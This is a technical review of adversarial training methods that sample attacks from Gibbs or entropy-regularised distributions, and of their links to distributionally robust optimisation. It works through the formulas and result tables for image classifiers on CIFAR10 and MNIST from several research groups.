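Since 2018, several machine-learning groups have trained networks on attacks drawn from a probability distribution, most of them using CIFAR10 or other photo datasets. They seldom consider an attacker's goals or the resources an attack takes. Instead, they calculate each attack's probability from the network's loss, usually with the Gibbs formula, so that more damaging attacks are sampled more often. A program can sample from this distribution using the gradients that PGD already uses, and the defender has to set only one or two parameters.

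### Two conditionals that do not fit together

In *Bayesian Adversarial Learning* (2018), Ye and Zhu object to the fixed perturbation ball. They call the worst case inside it a "point estimate" of the attack, and warn that robustness may fall sharply when an attacker goes beyond the ball. They let the attacker change the data by any amount, at a price. Let $\tilde D$ be an attacked copy of the training set $D$, let $c(\tilde D, D)$ be the cost of the changes, and let $\alpha$ be the weight on that cost. Their program alternates between two draws:

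$$p(\theta\mid\tilde D)\propto e^{-L(\tilde D;\theta)}\,p(\theta), \qquad p(\tilde D\mid\theta,D)\propto e^{L(\tilde D;\theta)-\alpha c(\tilde D,D)}.$$

The formula for $\theta$ is Bayes' rule for a developer who treats the attacked data as genuine. The formula for $\tilde D$ is a Gibbs attack distribution whose reference density falls as the changes become harder to make. Drawing from the two formulas in turn is called Gibbs sampling. If both formulas are conditionals of one joint distribution, the draws normally converge to that distribution.

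Arce and colleagues showed that no such joint distribution exists. It would have to equal $e^{-L(\tilde D;\theta)}\,p(\theta)$ times a function of the data alone, but the attacker's formula would make that function proportional to $e^{2L(\tilde D;\theta)-\alpha c(\tilde D,D)}$, which depends on $\theta$.

The last step needs a small qualification because the constant of proportionality may depend on $\theta$. The contradiction would disappear if the loss were a function of $\theta$ plus a function of $\tilde D$, but then each attack would raise the loss of every network by the same amount, and there would be no point in choosing between networks.

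A toy case shows how the two formulas conflict. Suppose network 1 has a loss of 0 on attacked data set A and 1 on B, while network 2 has a loss of 1 on A and 0 on B. The prior is flat and attacks carry no penalty. Given A, the developer's formula picks network 1 with probability 0.73. Given network 1, the attacker's formula picks A with probability 0.27. Over a long run, network 1 and data set A appear together in 37% of the pairs the program records just after drawing a network, but in 13% of those it records just after drawing the data.

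The draws in this example settle into a stable pattern, but that pattern is not the posterior of any model. Other samplers of this kind may never settle. Xi'an, in *Bayesian GANs [#2]*, tried such a sampler on a model that pits a data generator against a detector of fake data. Each side had one parameter and a flat prior, and the sampler had no stationary distribution to converge to.

The proof undermines the use of the sampled parameters as a measure of uncertainty about $\theta$. It does not affect how well the trained networks resist attacks, and Ye and Zhu reported better results than existing adversarial training. The attacker's formula can also still be used by itself. A defender who draws attacks from it and fits a single network to them by gradient descent is minimising a loss, so she does not need a joint distribution. Most of the later methods work this way.

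### Why a learned distribution collapses

Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, fit one network against a separate attack distribution for each training image. Where adversarial training searches the ball for the worst perturbation, they search for the worst distribution $q$ over perturbations in the ball:

$$\min_\theta \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{q_i}\; \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim q_i}\big[L(\theta,x_i+\delta,y_i)\big].$$

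So far, the problem is still adversarial training, because the average loss is highest when the distribution puts all its probability on the worst attack.

To keep the attack distribution $q$ from collapsing to a point, Dong and colleagues add $\lambda$ times its entropy, $H(q)=-\mathbb{E}_q[\log q]$, to the inner objective. Entropy is high when $q$ is spread out and falls toward minus infinity as $q$ narrows to a point. If $q$ may be any density on the ball, the solution is $q\propto e^{L/\lambda}$, the Gibbs attack distribution with $\gamma=1/\lambda$ and a uniform reference. The maximum is then the entropic objective plus a constant that, for fixed $\lambda$, depends only on the size of the ball.

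Because $q$ maximises the whole inner objective, the program can hold $q$ fixed while updating $\theta$. Dong and colleagues justify this by proving a version of Danskin's theorem.

The program searches a smaller family of distributions. In the basic version, each pixel moves by $\varepsilon\tanh(u)$, where $u$ is normally distributed and the tanh keeps the change inside the ball. For every image, the program takes seven gradient steps on the means and standard deviations, with five sampled attacks per step. This makes it about five times slower than adversarial training with the same number of steps. Two faster versions train a generator network to produce the distributions. One generator takes an image and returns the means and standard deviations. The other takes an image and some random numbers and returns an attack directly. The density of the resulting distribution is unknown, so the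 program uses a lower bound on its entropy.

The results below are for a 28-layer wide residual network on CIFAR10, at $\varepsilon=8/255$. The last column gives the share of images that the network classified correctly under every white-box attack tested. These attacks included FGSM, PGD, PGD with momentum, an attack using Carlini and Wagner's loss, and an attack on the network's internal features.

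| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | 100-step PGD (%) | All attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 86.9 | 49.4 | 48.3 |
| Distribution fitted to each image | 86.9 | 51.7 | 50.6 |
| Generator of means and standard deviations | 87.8 | 51.3 | 50.0 |
| Generator of attacks | 88.0 | 51.2 | 49.8 |

The last column helps identify defences that resist only some attacks. For example, feature scattering, a rival method, classified 70.9% of images correctly under 20-step PGD but only 37.5% under the attack on features. The learned distributions resisted all the attacks. They also kept an advantage of one to two points under SPSA, which estimates gradients from the network's outputs, so they probably did not just make gradients harder to follow.

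The gain of about two points over adversarial training shrinks with better training settings. When Dong and colleagues adopted early stopping and a different weight decay from a stronger version of adversarial training, accuracy under 100-step PGD was 54.2% for adversarial training, 55.0% for the distribution fitted to each image, and 54.6% and 54.4% for the two generators. On CIFAR-100, with the original settings, accuracy under all attacks rose from 24.5% to 27.1%. The generators did better than adversarial training even though they draw only one attack per step, so extra computation in the search for attacks is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

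### How weak is a sampled attacker?

How far the entropy term moves the attacker from the worst case depends on the number of pixels. Suppose the loss is linear in the perturbation, with gradient entries of equal size, and the worst attack raises it by $M$. Under the Gibbs attack distribution, each of the $d$ pixel values moves independently by $u\varepsilon$. Here $u$ lies between −1 and 1, positive values raise the loss, and the density of $u$ is proportional to $\exp(\gamma M u/d)$. When $\gamma M/d$ is small, the mean of $u$ is about $\gamma M/(3d)$. A sampled attack then raises the loss by

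$$\frac{\gamma M^2}{3d}$$

on average.

Dong and colleagues set $\lambda=0.01$, so $\gamma=100$. For a robust network with $M=1$ and the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR10 image, the average increase would be 0.011, about 1% of the worst case. Training on such weak attacks would be like training on noise, which gives almost no protection against PGD. But the networks Dong and colleagues trained do resist PGD, and attacks drawn from the learned distributions did about as much damage as PGD's.

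The program therefore probably did not solve the problem as printed, which sums the entropy over all pixel values. Seven gradient steps may stop far short of the optimum, or the code may average the entropy over the pixel values. Averaging would multiply $\gamma$ by 3,072 and give sampled attacks about 99% of the worst-case increase. In either case, the method that worked seems much closer to min-max training than the formula implies.

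The sampled attacks are still more varied than those PGD produces. Against an ordinary network, sampled attacks on the same image were on average 1.95 apart in Euclidean distance, compared with 1.56 for PGD from random starting points. Dong and colleagues also tried five values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 with the generator that outputs means and standard deviations. Robustness generally improved as $\lambda$ rose, then declined when $\lambda$ became too large. Some spread therefore seems to help, possibly because the network cannot adapt to the patterns of a single search algorithm.

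### Particles in the ball

Other methods sample the Gibbs distribution without fitting a family to it. *Adversarially Robust Learning via Entropic Regularization* (Jagatap et al., 2020) introduces ATENT, which averages the loss over a density that rises with the loss and falls with the squared distance from the original input. ATENT draws attacks by Langevin dynamics, applying the noisy gradient steps to the input instead of the parameters. Its attack distribution resembles the one in Ye and Zhu's method, but ATENT fits a single network to the attacks.

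Abram, short for Adversarial Bayesian Particle Sampler, is the algorithm that Ding and colleagues built for their Gibbs objective. A particle here is one perturbation that the program keeps and moves around the ball. For each training example the program does the following:

1. It starts $N$ particles at random points in the ball, or takes over the particles from the previous training step.
2. It moves each particle $T$ times by $\xi \leftarrow \Pi\big(\xi + h\nabla_\xi L + \gamma^{-1}\sqrt{2h}\,w\big)$, where $h$ is the step size, $w$ is standard normal noise and $\Pi$ projects the particle back into the ball.
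3. It computes the average of the gradients $\nabla_\theta L$ over the particles, and the covariance between the particles' losses and those gradients.
4. It updates the network by $\theta \leftarrow \theta - h\,\big(\overline{\nabla_\theta L} + \gamma\,\widehat{\mathrm{Cov}}(L,\nabla_\theta L)\big)$.

Dong and colleagues' program needs no covariance term because its attack distribution maximises the whole inner objective, including the entropy. Ding and colleagues' objective does need the term, because it consists of the average loss alone, which the Gibbs distribution does not maximise.

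Ding and colleagues prove that, as the number of particles grows, the continuous-time version of Abram approaches a McKean–Vlasov equation, in which each particle's motion depends on the distribution of all the particles. They also prove that, for certain simple problems, the solution of this equation converges to the best $\theta$ exponentially fast. This second result is unlikely to apply to neural networks, because their losses have many minima.

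The full algorithm needs $N$ particles for every image in a batch, which takes too much computation for large data sets. A mini-batch version gives each image one particle and computes the covariance across the batch. The test attacks in the table used $\varepsilon=0.1$ on MNIST and $\varepsilon=8/255$ on CIFAR10, and Abram's training attacks had twice those radii. The Wasserstein attack measures a change by how far it moves brightness across the image, and the Bayesian attack is a draw from Abram's sampler.

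| Data | Training | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | Wasserstein (%) | Bayesian (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Abram | 92.41 | 78.24 | 86.27 | 92.43 |
| MNIST | Abram, mini-batch | 99.28 | 95.86 | 96.51 | 99.29 |
| MNIST | FGSM | 99.44 | 98.85 | 96.97 | 99.44 |
| CIFAR10 | Abram, mini-batch | 65.35 | 11.22 | 58.04 | 62.52 |
| CIFAR10 | FGSM | 55.61 | 43.65 | 55.30 | 55.83 |

On CIFAR10, mini-batch Abram has higher clean accuracy than FGSM training but is far less robust to PGD. On MNIST, its accuracy is slightly lower than that of FGSM training under PGD and much lower under Carlini and Wagner's attack (5.1% against 62.6%). Ding and colleagues conclude that Abram can prevent certain attacks, especially Bayesian ones, but is weaker overall than the usual optimisation-based methods.

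Even the success against Bayesian attacks is weak evidence that the defence works. On MNIST, these attacks changed each network's accuracy by at most 0.02 points, so there was nothing to defend against. On CIFAR10, Ding and colleagues set $\gamma=0.001$ for the attack, which multiplies the noise in step 2 by 1,000 and makes the attack practically random.

The training settings probably explain the poor result under PGD. If the worst attack on a CIFAR10 image raises the loss by 10, a perfectly sampled Gibbs attack with $\gamma=1$ would raise it by only about 0.01. The actual sampler is even noisier than a perfect one. At $h=\varepsilon=16/255$, each step adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.35 to every pixel value, more than five times the radius of the ball. If the ball limits each pixel separately, the projection leaves about 86% of the values at the edge, on a side chosen almost at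 random. Abram's training attacks on CIFAR10 were therefore close to random noise of the largest allowed size, so the experiment hardly tested an attacker who prefers damaging attacks.

The mini-batch version also changes the meaning of the covariance. With one particle per image, losses differ mainly because some images are harder than others. The update weights each image in proportion to $1+\gamma(L_i-\bar L)$, where $\bar L$ is the average loss in the batch. At $\gamma=1$, an image whose loss is more than one unit below the average gets a negative weight, and the update increases its loss. This may have lowered Abram's clean accuracy.

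The FGSM network's clean accuracy is also surprisingly low, at 55.61%. A similar network trained with PGD reached 82.0% on clean images in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Ding and colleagues trained for only 30 passes through the data. If they also trained the FGSM network at twice the test radius, that could explain much of the difference.

### A sampler with the noise turned down

Zhang and colleagues' *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* comes close to minimising the entropic objective if its attacks really are draws from a Gibbs distribution. Their published settings suggest that they are not. At each step, the sampler adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every pixel, then takes a gradient step of size 0.3 to increase

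$$0.42\,L(\theta,x+\delta,y) - 0.3\,\|\delta\|^2 .$$

Langevin dynamics needs noise with a variance of twice the step size to sample a density proportional to the exponential of this expression, which here means a standard deviation of 0.77. The variance used is 600,000 times smaller, which has roughly the same effect as multiplying the exponent by 600,000.

Sampling this way leaves hardly any randomness in the attack. Each step multiplies the old perturbation by 0.82 and adds 0.126 times the gradient of the loss. If the gradient stays the same, the starting point has almost no influence after 100 steps. The remaining noise has a standard deviation of about 0.0014 per pixel, roughly a third of one brightness level out of 255. Where the loss is curved, different starting points may still lead to different attacks, as they do with PGD.

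The method probably worked because the noise was low. Taken literally, the formula has a reference distribution with a standard deviation of 1.29 per pixel, where black is 0 and white is 1, so draws from it would look little like the original photograph. The published program is closer to adversarial training that penalizes distance instead of confining attacks to a ball. This would also explain why its networks resist PGD much better than networks trained on noise.

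Zhang and colleagues compared their method with training on FGSM and PGD attacks, two logit-pairing methods, an earlier method for probabilistic robustness, and the adversarial training variants TRADES and MART. They tested two networks on each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Under the strongest random noise, their method beat the best of the others by 1.9, 0.3, 3.5 and 0.6 points. Under 20-step PGD at $\varepsilon=8/255$, it trailed ordinary PGD training by 5 to 15 points.

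Chance could explain most of these gains under noise. When Zhang and colleagues removed their weights, which make damaging attacks count less, the larger network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 under the strongest noise fell from 67.1% to 64.0%. But the weights are proportional to $e^{-0.001L}$, so a difference of 10 units in the loss $L$ changes a weight by only 1%. Adding the same weights to FGSM training on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to 42.6% for the larger network, but left it near 0% for the smaller one. Such small changes in the weights are unlikely to have these effects directly. FGSM training is known to collapse suddenly in some runs, and differences of a few points between single runs are common. Repeated runs would show whether the gains are due to chance, but Zhang and colleagues report one figure per setting, without error bars.

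### Distributions over features

In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Uncertainty-Aware Distributional Adversarial Training*, Dong, Qu and colleagues (2024) argue that a network trained on one attack per image may overfit to those attacks. (Junhao Dong leads this group, and Yinpeng Dong led the 2020 work.) Sampling many attacks per image would take a lot of computation, so they run PGD once and then vary the attacked image's features, the numbers that an intermediate layer of the network computes from it.

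The method summarises the attacked image's features by the mean and variance of each channel (one grid of numbers in the layer). It estimates the uncertainty in these values from the intermediate images PGD produced before the final attack and from attacks in earlier passes through the data. It then shifts the values at random to simulate more attacks.

The training loss resembles that of TRADES, which adds a penalty to the clean loss. The TRADES penalty measures the largest divergence between the network's predictions for an image and for its attacked version. Here the penalty compares predictions on the shifted features with predictions on a "refined" image, which a gradient step has made easier to classify by lowering the loss. This avoids pulling predictions for attacked images towards clean predictions that are already wrong.

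To justify a Gaussian model, the group attacked each CIFAR10 image 1,000 times with PGD and tested the resulting features for normality. The test did not reject a normal distribution in 97.4% of cases, and the average p-value was 0.51, close to the 95% and 0.5 expected from normal data. These results are good evidence about where PGD ends up from random starting points, but they have no bearing on what attackers will do.

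A later version of the paper, retitled *Survival of the Fittest Perturbations*, replaces the random shifts with an evolutionary search. For each image, the program generates eight candidate shifts and trains on the two that change the prediction most. The group proves that the expected penalty lies between the average over all candidate shifts and a blend of the averages over the worst eighth and the worst quarter. Selecting shifts by how much they change the prediction therefore moves the method back towards training on the worst case.

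The later version compares this search with nine other methods, using a ResNet-18 and $\varepsilon=8/255$. Of those nine, DHAT had the best score against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, though it tied for best on SVHN.

| Data | Training | Clean (%) | 20-step PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8 | 51.4 | 47.7 |
| CIFAR10 | DHAT | 85.6 | 54.5 | 50.3 |
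| CIFAR10 | Evolutionary search | 86.8 | 55.8 | 52.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial (PGD) | 57.4 | 28.4 | 23.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | DHAT | 60.7 | 31.5 | 26.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Evolutionary search | 62.3 | 33.2 | 27.4 |
| SVHN | Adversarial (PGD) | 92.5 | 50.6 | 46.1 |
| SVHN | DHAT | 93.4 | 58.9 | 52.6 |
| SVHN | Evolutionary search | 93.8 | 60.0 | 53.5 |

The gains of about one to two points over DHAT hold on all three data sets and under a demanding attack, which makes them more convincing than the results for random noise. But the method also matches the gradients and feature statistics of attacked and refined images and uses separate normalisation layers for the two kinds of image, so we cannot tell from the comparison how much of the gain comes from the distribution.

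### Which of these distributions is a belief?

If an attack distribution expresses a belief about attackers, a defender who learns something about them should change it. By this test, Ye and Zhu's method has the strongest claim to express such a belief. Its cost term describes the attacker's cost for each change, and they put a distribution on the attacker's behaviour because they are uncertain about it. But every attacker in their model wants to raise the training loss, so the method cannot represent a fraudster who gains only from certain mistakes.

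Ding and colleagues describe their distribution in two ways. The first description is of a Bayesian attacker who starts from a uniform prior over the ball and updates it with the "likelihood" $e^{\gamma L}$. The second treats the Gibbs average as a relaxation of min-max training that avoids a hard maximisation. The second description fits their work better, since they give no reason to expect an attacker who knows the gradient to choose attacks at random.

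The remaining methods use the distribution as an optimisation tool. Yinpeng Dong's group adds entropy to stop the distribution from collapsing, and evaluates $\lambda$ by the robustness it produces. Their hope that the distribution will cover the outputs of many attack algorithms is a limited kind of belief. ATENT's density is a smoothed substitute for the worst case. Zhang and colleagues use damaging attacks to estimate an average over random noise more efficiently. Junhao Dong's group uses the variation in one algorithm's results, which they call uncertainty, to make the training data more diverse.

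A Gibbs distribution can, however, be a forecast of the attacker's choice. Suppose an attacker has a finite list of attacks and judges the value of each as its loss $L$ plus an independent random error. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution with scale $1/\gamma$, he picks each attack with probability proportional to $e^{\gamma L}$. Economists use this model, called logit choice, for people who choose imperfectly between options. In ARA terms, $F$ represents the errors, and $\gamma$ measures how accurately the attacker judges his options.

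The model makes little sense for individual images in a ball. It would give the attacker an independent error for each of a vast number of nearly identical images, so the attacker would usually choose one of the many mediocre attacks over one of the few good ones. By the formula $\gamma M^2/(3d)$, quadrupling the number of pixels cuts the expected damage to a quarter if $\gamma$ and $M$ stay the same, even though the attacker has not changed. A defender who wants $\gamma$ to describe a person could apply the Gibbs formula to a short list of attack methods, such as FGSM, PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack. The number of pixels would then affect the forecast only through the damage that each method does.

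## How does adversarial training relate to distributionally robust optimisation?

A Gibbs attack distribution can also come from an attacker who makes no mistakes, if he maximises the defender's expected loss minus a penalty for departing from a reference distribution. This problem belongs to distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), in which a decision-maker who does not know the relevant probability distribution minimises the highest expected loss over a set of distributions. Adversarial training is also a DRO problem, but its set of distributions is much larger.

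### Every distribution on the ball

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) describes DRO as a blend of two older methods, stochastic programming and robust optimisation. In stochastic programming, the decision-maker knows the distribution of the uncertain quantity and minimises the expected loss. In robust optimisation, she knows only which values are possible and minimises the worst-case loss. Herbert Scarf combined the two in a 1958 study of how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. He looked for the order that does best under the worst distribution with that mean and variance.

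A DRO problem has the form

$$\min_\theta\;\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\;\mathbb{E}_Q[L],$$

where $\mathcal{Q}$ is the ambiguity set, the set of distributions that the decision-maker allows for. For a single training example, let $\mathcal{Q}$ contain every distribution on the perturbation ball $B_\varepsilon(x)$. Then

$$\sup_{q \text{ on } B_\varepsilon(x)}\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim q}\big[L(\theta,x',y)\big]=\max_{z\in B_\varepsilon(x)}L(\theta,z,y),$$

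because a point mass on the worst attack gives the highest expected loss. A defender who is certain of the worst attack therefore has the same objective as one who will not rule out any distribution on the ball.

### The cost of moving probability

To extend this from one example to the whole data distribution, we need a distance between distributions. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. A transport plan $M$ states how much probability goes from each point $z$ to each point $z'$, and

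$$W_p(P,Q)=\inf_M\big(\mathbb{E}_M[d(z,z')^p]\big)^{1/p}$$

is the average distance under the best plan, with long moves counting for more as $p$ rises. In the limit, $W_\infty$ is the longest distance that any probability has to travel. Suppose half the inputs are at 0 and half at 1, and an attacker shifts the first half to 0.2. Then $W_1=0.10$, $W_2=0.14$ and $W_\infty=0.20$.

Adversarial training is DRO over a $W_\infty$ ball around the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$:

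$$\sup_{Q:\,W_\infty(Q,\mathcal{D})\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[L]=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{z\in B_\varepsilon(x)}L(\theta,z,y)\Big].$$

If $W_\infty$ is at most $\varepsilon$, some transport plan moves no probability mass further than $\varepsilon$. Each input then stays inside its own ball, so its loss is at most the maximum over that ball. Conversely, an attacker who moves every input to the worst point in its ball stays within the limit and attains the right-hand side.

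Kuhn and colleagues prove this for inputs in a closed and bounded set and a loss that is upper semicontinuous, which means it never jumps upwards as one moves away from a point. Every ball then contains a worst point, and the attacker can choose one for each input in a way that defines a probability distribution. Cross-entropy on images with pixel values from 0 to 1 meets these conditions if the network is continuous and never gives a label zero probability. A loss that counts mistakes also meets them if ties between labels count as mistakes.

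Because $\mathcal{D}$ is a distribution over pairs of inputs and labels, an attacker who can move probability in any direction could mislabel a photograph of a cat without changing the image. *Adversarial flows* (2024) prevents this by using a distance that is infinite between points with different labels. For $W_\infty$, any distance greater than $\varepsilon$ between different labels is enough.

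### One budget for all inputs

With a finite $p$, the limit applies to an average over inputs, so an attacker can save on some inputs and spend more on others. Staib and Jegelka (2017), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, prove that the worst case over a $W_p$ ball is at least as high as the adversarial training objective for every $p$, with equality at $p=\infty$. They also show that, for a training set of $n$ examples, the attacker's problem is very nearly

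$$\max_{x_1',\dots,x_n'}\frac1n\sum_i L(\theta,x_i',y_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac1n\sum_i d(x_i',x_i)^p\le\varepsilon^p.$$

The small error arises because the true worst distribution may split one input between two destinations.

Suppose there are two inputs and $\varepsilon=1$. The loss rises by 3 per unit of distance for the first input and by 1 for the second.

| p | Distance moved, steep input | Distance moved, flat input | Average rise in loss |
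|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 1.34 | 0.45 | 2.24 |
| ∞ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Under a $W_p$ limit of $\varepsilon$, the attacker can move a share $(\varepsilon/\Delta)^p$ of the inputs by a distance $\Delta$. With $p=2$, this allows 1% of the images to move ten times as far as the usual $\varepsilon$-ball permits, perhaps far enough to turn a 2 into a genuine 7 that still carries the label 2. A classifier should not resist that attack, because the image now shows a 7. For $p=1$ and a convex loss on an unbounded space, Kuhn and colleagues show that the attacker does best by moving an ever smaller share of the probability ever further.

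They also solve a mixed case, the Lévy–Prokhorov ball, which uses a single limit $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1 for both distance and probability. The attacker first moves every input to the worst point within $\varepsilon$, then takes the share $\varepsilon$ of inputs that still have the lowest losses and moves them to the worst point anywhere. This ball might suit a defender who expects small changes to most inputs and complete forgeries of a few.

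Staib and Jegelka hoped that training against a Wasserstein ball would also help on new data. If the true data distribution is within $\varepsilon_1$ of the training set, then by the triangle inequality, training against a ball of radius $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$ protects the network against every distribution within $\varepsilon_2$ of the true one. But $\varepsilon_1$ is probably large for images. In the worst case, the distance between a sample of size $n$ and its source shrinks only like $n^{-1/d}$ in $d$ dimensions. For MNIST, with 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, that factor is 0.986. Real digits vary in far fewer than 784 ways, so the actual distance should shrink faster.

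In their experiments on MNIST, training against the larger set did no better than ordinary adversarial training. They trained networks against a $W_2$ ball with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and tested them with iterative FGSM. Ordinary adversarial training with 15 gradient steps gave the lowest error, and one-step adversarial training was about as good as the better of their two DRO algorithms. As they raised $p$ from 2 to 7, the results approached those of one-step adversarial training and the distances for individual images clustered around 0.1, as the theory predicts.

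Staib and Jegelka suggest that their algorithms may have missed the optimum, or that training may have reduced the loss on uneven attacks at the expense of a higher loss on evenly spread ones. The second explanation would make the test unfair to DRO, because the test gave every image the same budget. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023) later constructed attacks that share a budget across images, which its authors believed were the first of their kind. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) uses such attacks in training. Its method resembles that of Yinpeng Dong's group, but with a Wasserstein distance in place of the entropy term.

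### An attacker who pays for distance

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, replace the limit on distance with a price. Let $c(x',x)$ be the cost of changing $x$ into $x'$, let $W_c$ be the lowest average cost of turning one distribution into another, and let $\lambda$ be the price per unit of cost. With labels fixed, they show that

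$$\sup_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[L]-\lambda W_c(Q,\mathcal{D})\big\}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\phi_\lambda(x,y)\big],$$

$$\phi_\lambda(x,y)=\sup_{x'}\big\{L(\theta,x',y)-\lambda c(x',x)\big\}.$$

This follows because the penalty on $Q$ is $\lambda$ times the smallest average of $c$ over transport plans from $\mathcal{D}$ to $Q$. Choosing $Q$ to maximise the average loss minus this penalty is therefore the same as choosing any plan that starts from $\mathcal{D}$ to maximise the average of $L-\lambda c$. A plan can move each input independently of the others, so the attacker's best plan maximises $L-\lambda c$ separately for each input.

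The attacker is no longer confined to a fixed ball around each input. If the cost is squared distance and the loss rises by $g$ per unit of distance, he moves the input by $g/(2\lambda)$, so he moves inputs further where the loss is steeper. In the example with slopes 3 and 1, setting $\lambda=1.12$ gives exactly the moves in the $p=2$ row. In general, the worst-case expected loss under a limit $b$ on the average cost is the lowest value of $\lambda b+\mathbb{E}[\phi_\lambda]$ over all $\lambda\ge 0$.

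In terms of adversarial risk analysis (ARA), Sinha and colleagues drop the assumption that the attacker can make any perturbation within the ball without penalty. But the defender still knows the attacker's penalty and objective, so when an input has a single best attack, her forecast for that input is a point mass on that attack.

A large enough penalty weight $\lambda$ also makes the best attack easy to find. Suppose the gradient of the loss changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, and the penalty $c$ curves upwards at a rate of at least 1 in every direction. If $\lambda>K$, then $L-\lambda c$ has a single peak, and gradient ascent finds it quickly. This requires a smooth network, so Sinha and colleagues use ELU activation functions instead of the more common ReLUs, which are not smooth. They prove that training then converges to a stationary point, where the gradient in $\theta$ is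 zero, at about the same rate as ordinary training, though in practice it takes 5 to 10 times as long. However, a large $\lambda$ keeps the attacks small, so the guarantees cover only "small to moderate" robustness.

They also derive a certificate. If the loss is bounded, then with probability at least $1-e^{-t}$, for all networks, prices and limits at once,

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_c(Q,\mathcal{D})\le b}\mathbb{E}_Q[L]\le\lambda b+\frac1n\sum_i\phi_\lambda(x_i,y_i)+e_n(t).$$

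The developer can compute the first two terms from the training set. They give the tightest bound when $b$ equals the average cost of the attacks found there. The last term accounts for the difference between the sample and the population. It shrinks as $n$ grows but is larger for more flexible networks.

The certificate limits the average loss over the population, but not the loss on any one image. It also limits the error rate. When a network misclassifies an input, it gives the true label a probability of at most 1/2, so the loss is at least 0.69, and dividing the bound by 0.69 gives an upper limit on the share of mistakes. Sinha and colleagues concede that $e_n(t)$ may be too large for security-critical uses, and they leave it out when they plot the certificate.

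The experiments are small. One uses points in the plane and a network with hidden layers of 4 and 2 units, another uses MNIST and a network with three convolutional layers, and a third concerns reinforcement learning. On MNIST, every training method kept at least 99% clean accuracy. The penalised method resisted small PGD attacks better than FGSM or PGD training did, but it did worse against large ones. The single-peak condition held for 98% of the training images. For the other 2%, gradient ascent could have missed the worst attack, which would have made the certificate too low.

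Other groups had less success with the method. In Staib and Jegelka's tests, it performed worse than both one-step and iterative adversarial training, even under the Euclidean attacks it was designed for. Bui, Le and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*, could not get reasonable results from it on their benchmarks.

### PGD training and TRADES in one scheme

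Bui and colleagues wanted a DRO problem that also covers TRADES, whose penalty compares the network's predictions for clean and attacked images. They give the attacker two copies of each image and forbid it from changing the second copy or the label. Different losses on the two copies then reproduce PGD training (with the clean loss added), TRADES and a close variant of MART.

To recover the standard methods, they let the cost equal the distance inside the ball and infinity outside it, and set the limit on the average cost to $\varepsilon$. The objective is the lowest value over $\lambda$ of

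$$\lambda\varepsilon+\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)}\{L-\lambda\,d(x',x)\}\Big].$$

A positive $\lambda$ adds $\lambda\varepsilon$ to the first term and lowers the second by at most $\lambda\varepsilon$, so $\lambda=0$ minimises their sum and leaves only the maximum over the ball. Each move inside the ball contributes at most $\varepsilon$ to the average, so the limit on the average has no effect.

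Their new methods soften the edge of the ball. The cost rises steeply outside it but stays finite, and the program learns $\lambda$ during training. It raises the price when the average cost in a batch exceeds $\varepsilon$ and lowers it otherwise. These are the results for CIFAR10 with a ResNet at $\varepsilon=8/255$:

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | 200-step PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
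| PGD | 86.4 | 46.0 | 42.5 |
| PGD, soft ball | 86.4 | 48.9 | 44.8 |
| TRADES | 80.8 | 51.9 | 49.1 |
| TRADES, soft ball | 84.4 | 53.6 | 49.9 |
| MART | 81.9 | 53.3 | 48.2 |
| MART, soft ball | 80.1 | 54.1 | 49.1 |

The AutoAttack figures come from 1,000 test images, so each has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The soft ball's gains are consistent but small, at 0.5 to 0.9 points under AutoAttack on the full test set and with a larger network.

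They probably do not come from sharing a budget across images. By the end of training, 78% of the pixel changes in the soft-ball version of PGD training were slightly larger than $\varepsilon$, and none exceeded $1.1\varepsilon$. The attacks were therefore close to ordinary PGD attacks with a radius up to 10% larger. PGD training at that larger radius would be the right comparison, although it would probably lower clean accuracy, which the soft ball did not do here.

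On MNIST, where the training radius was 0.3, the soft versions did much better at larger radii. Under PGD attacks of radius 0.375, PGD training scored 6.8% and its soft version 79.2%, while TRADES scored 5.8% and its soft version 95.1%. Bui and colleagues tested these larger radii only with PGD, so part of the difference could come from attacks that PGD failed to find.

### Departing from a reference distribution

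The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence gives a different kind of ambiguity set. The divergence is infinite whenever a distribution puts probability where the reference has none, so a KL ball around a set of training images contains only reweighted versions of that set, with no new images. *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (Birrell and Shen, 2026) gives this as the reason such sets cannot describe adversarial examples on their own. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020) likewise finds no strong theoretical link between divergence-based sets and adversarial training, but finds a close one for Wasserstein sets.

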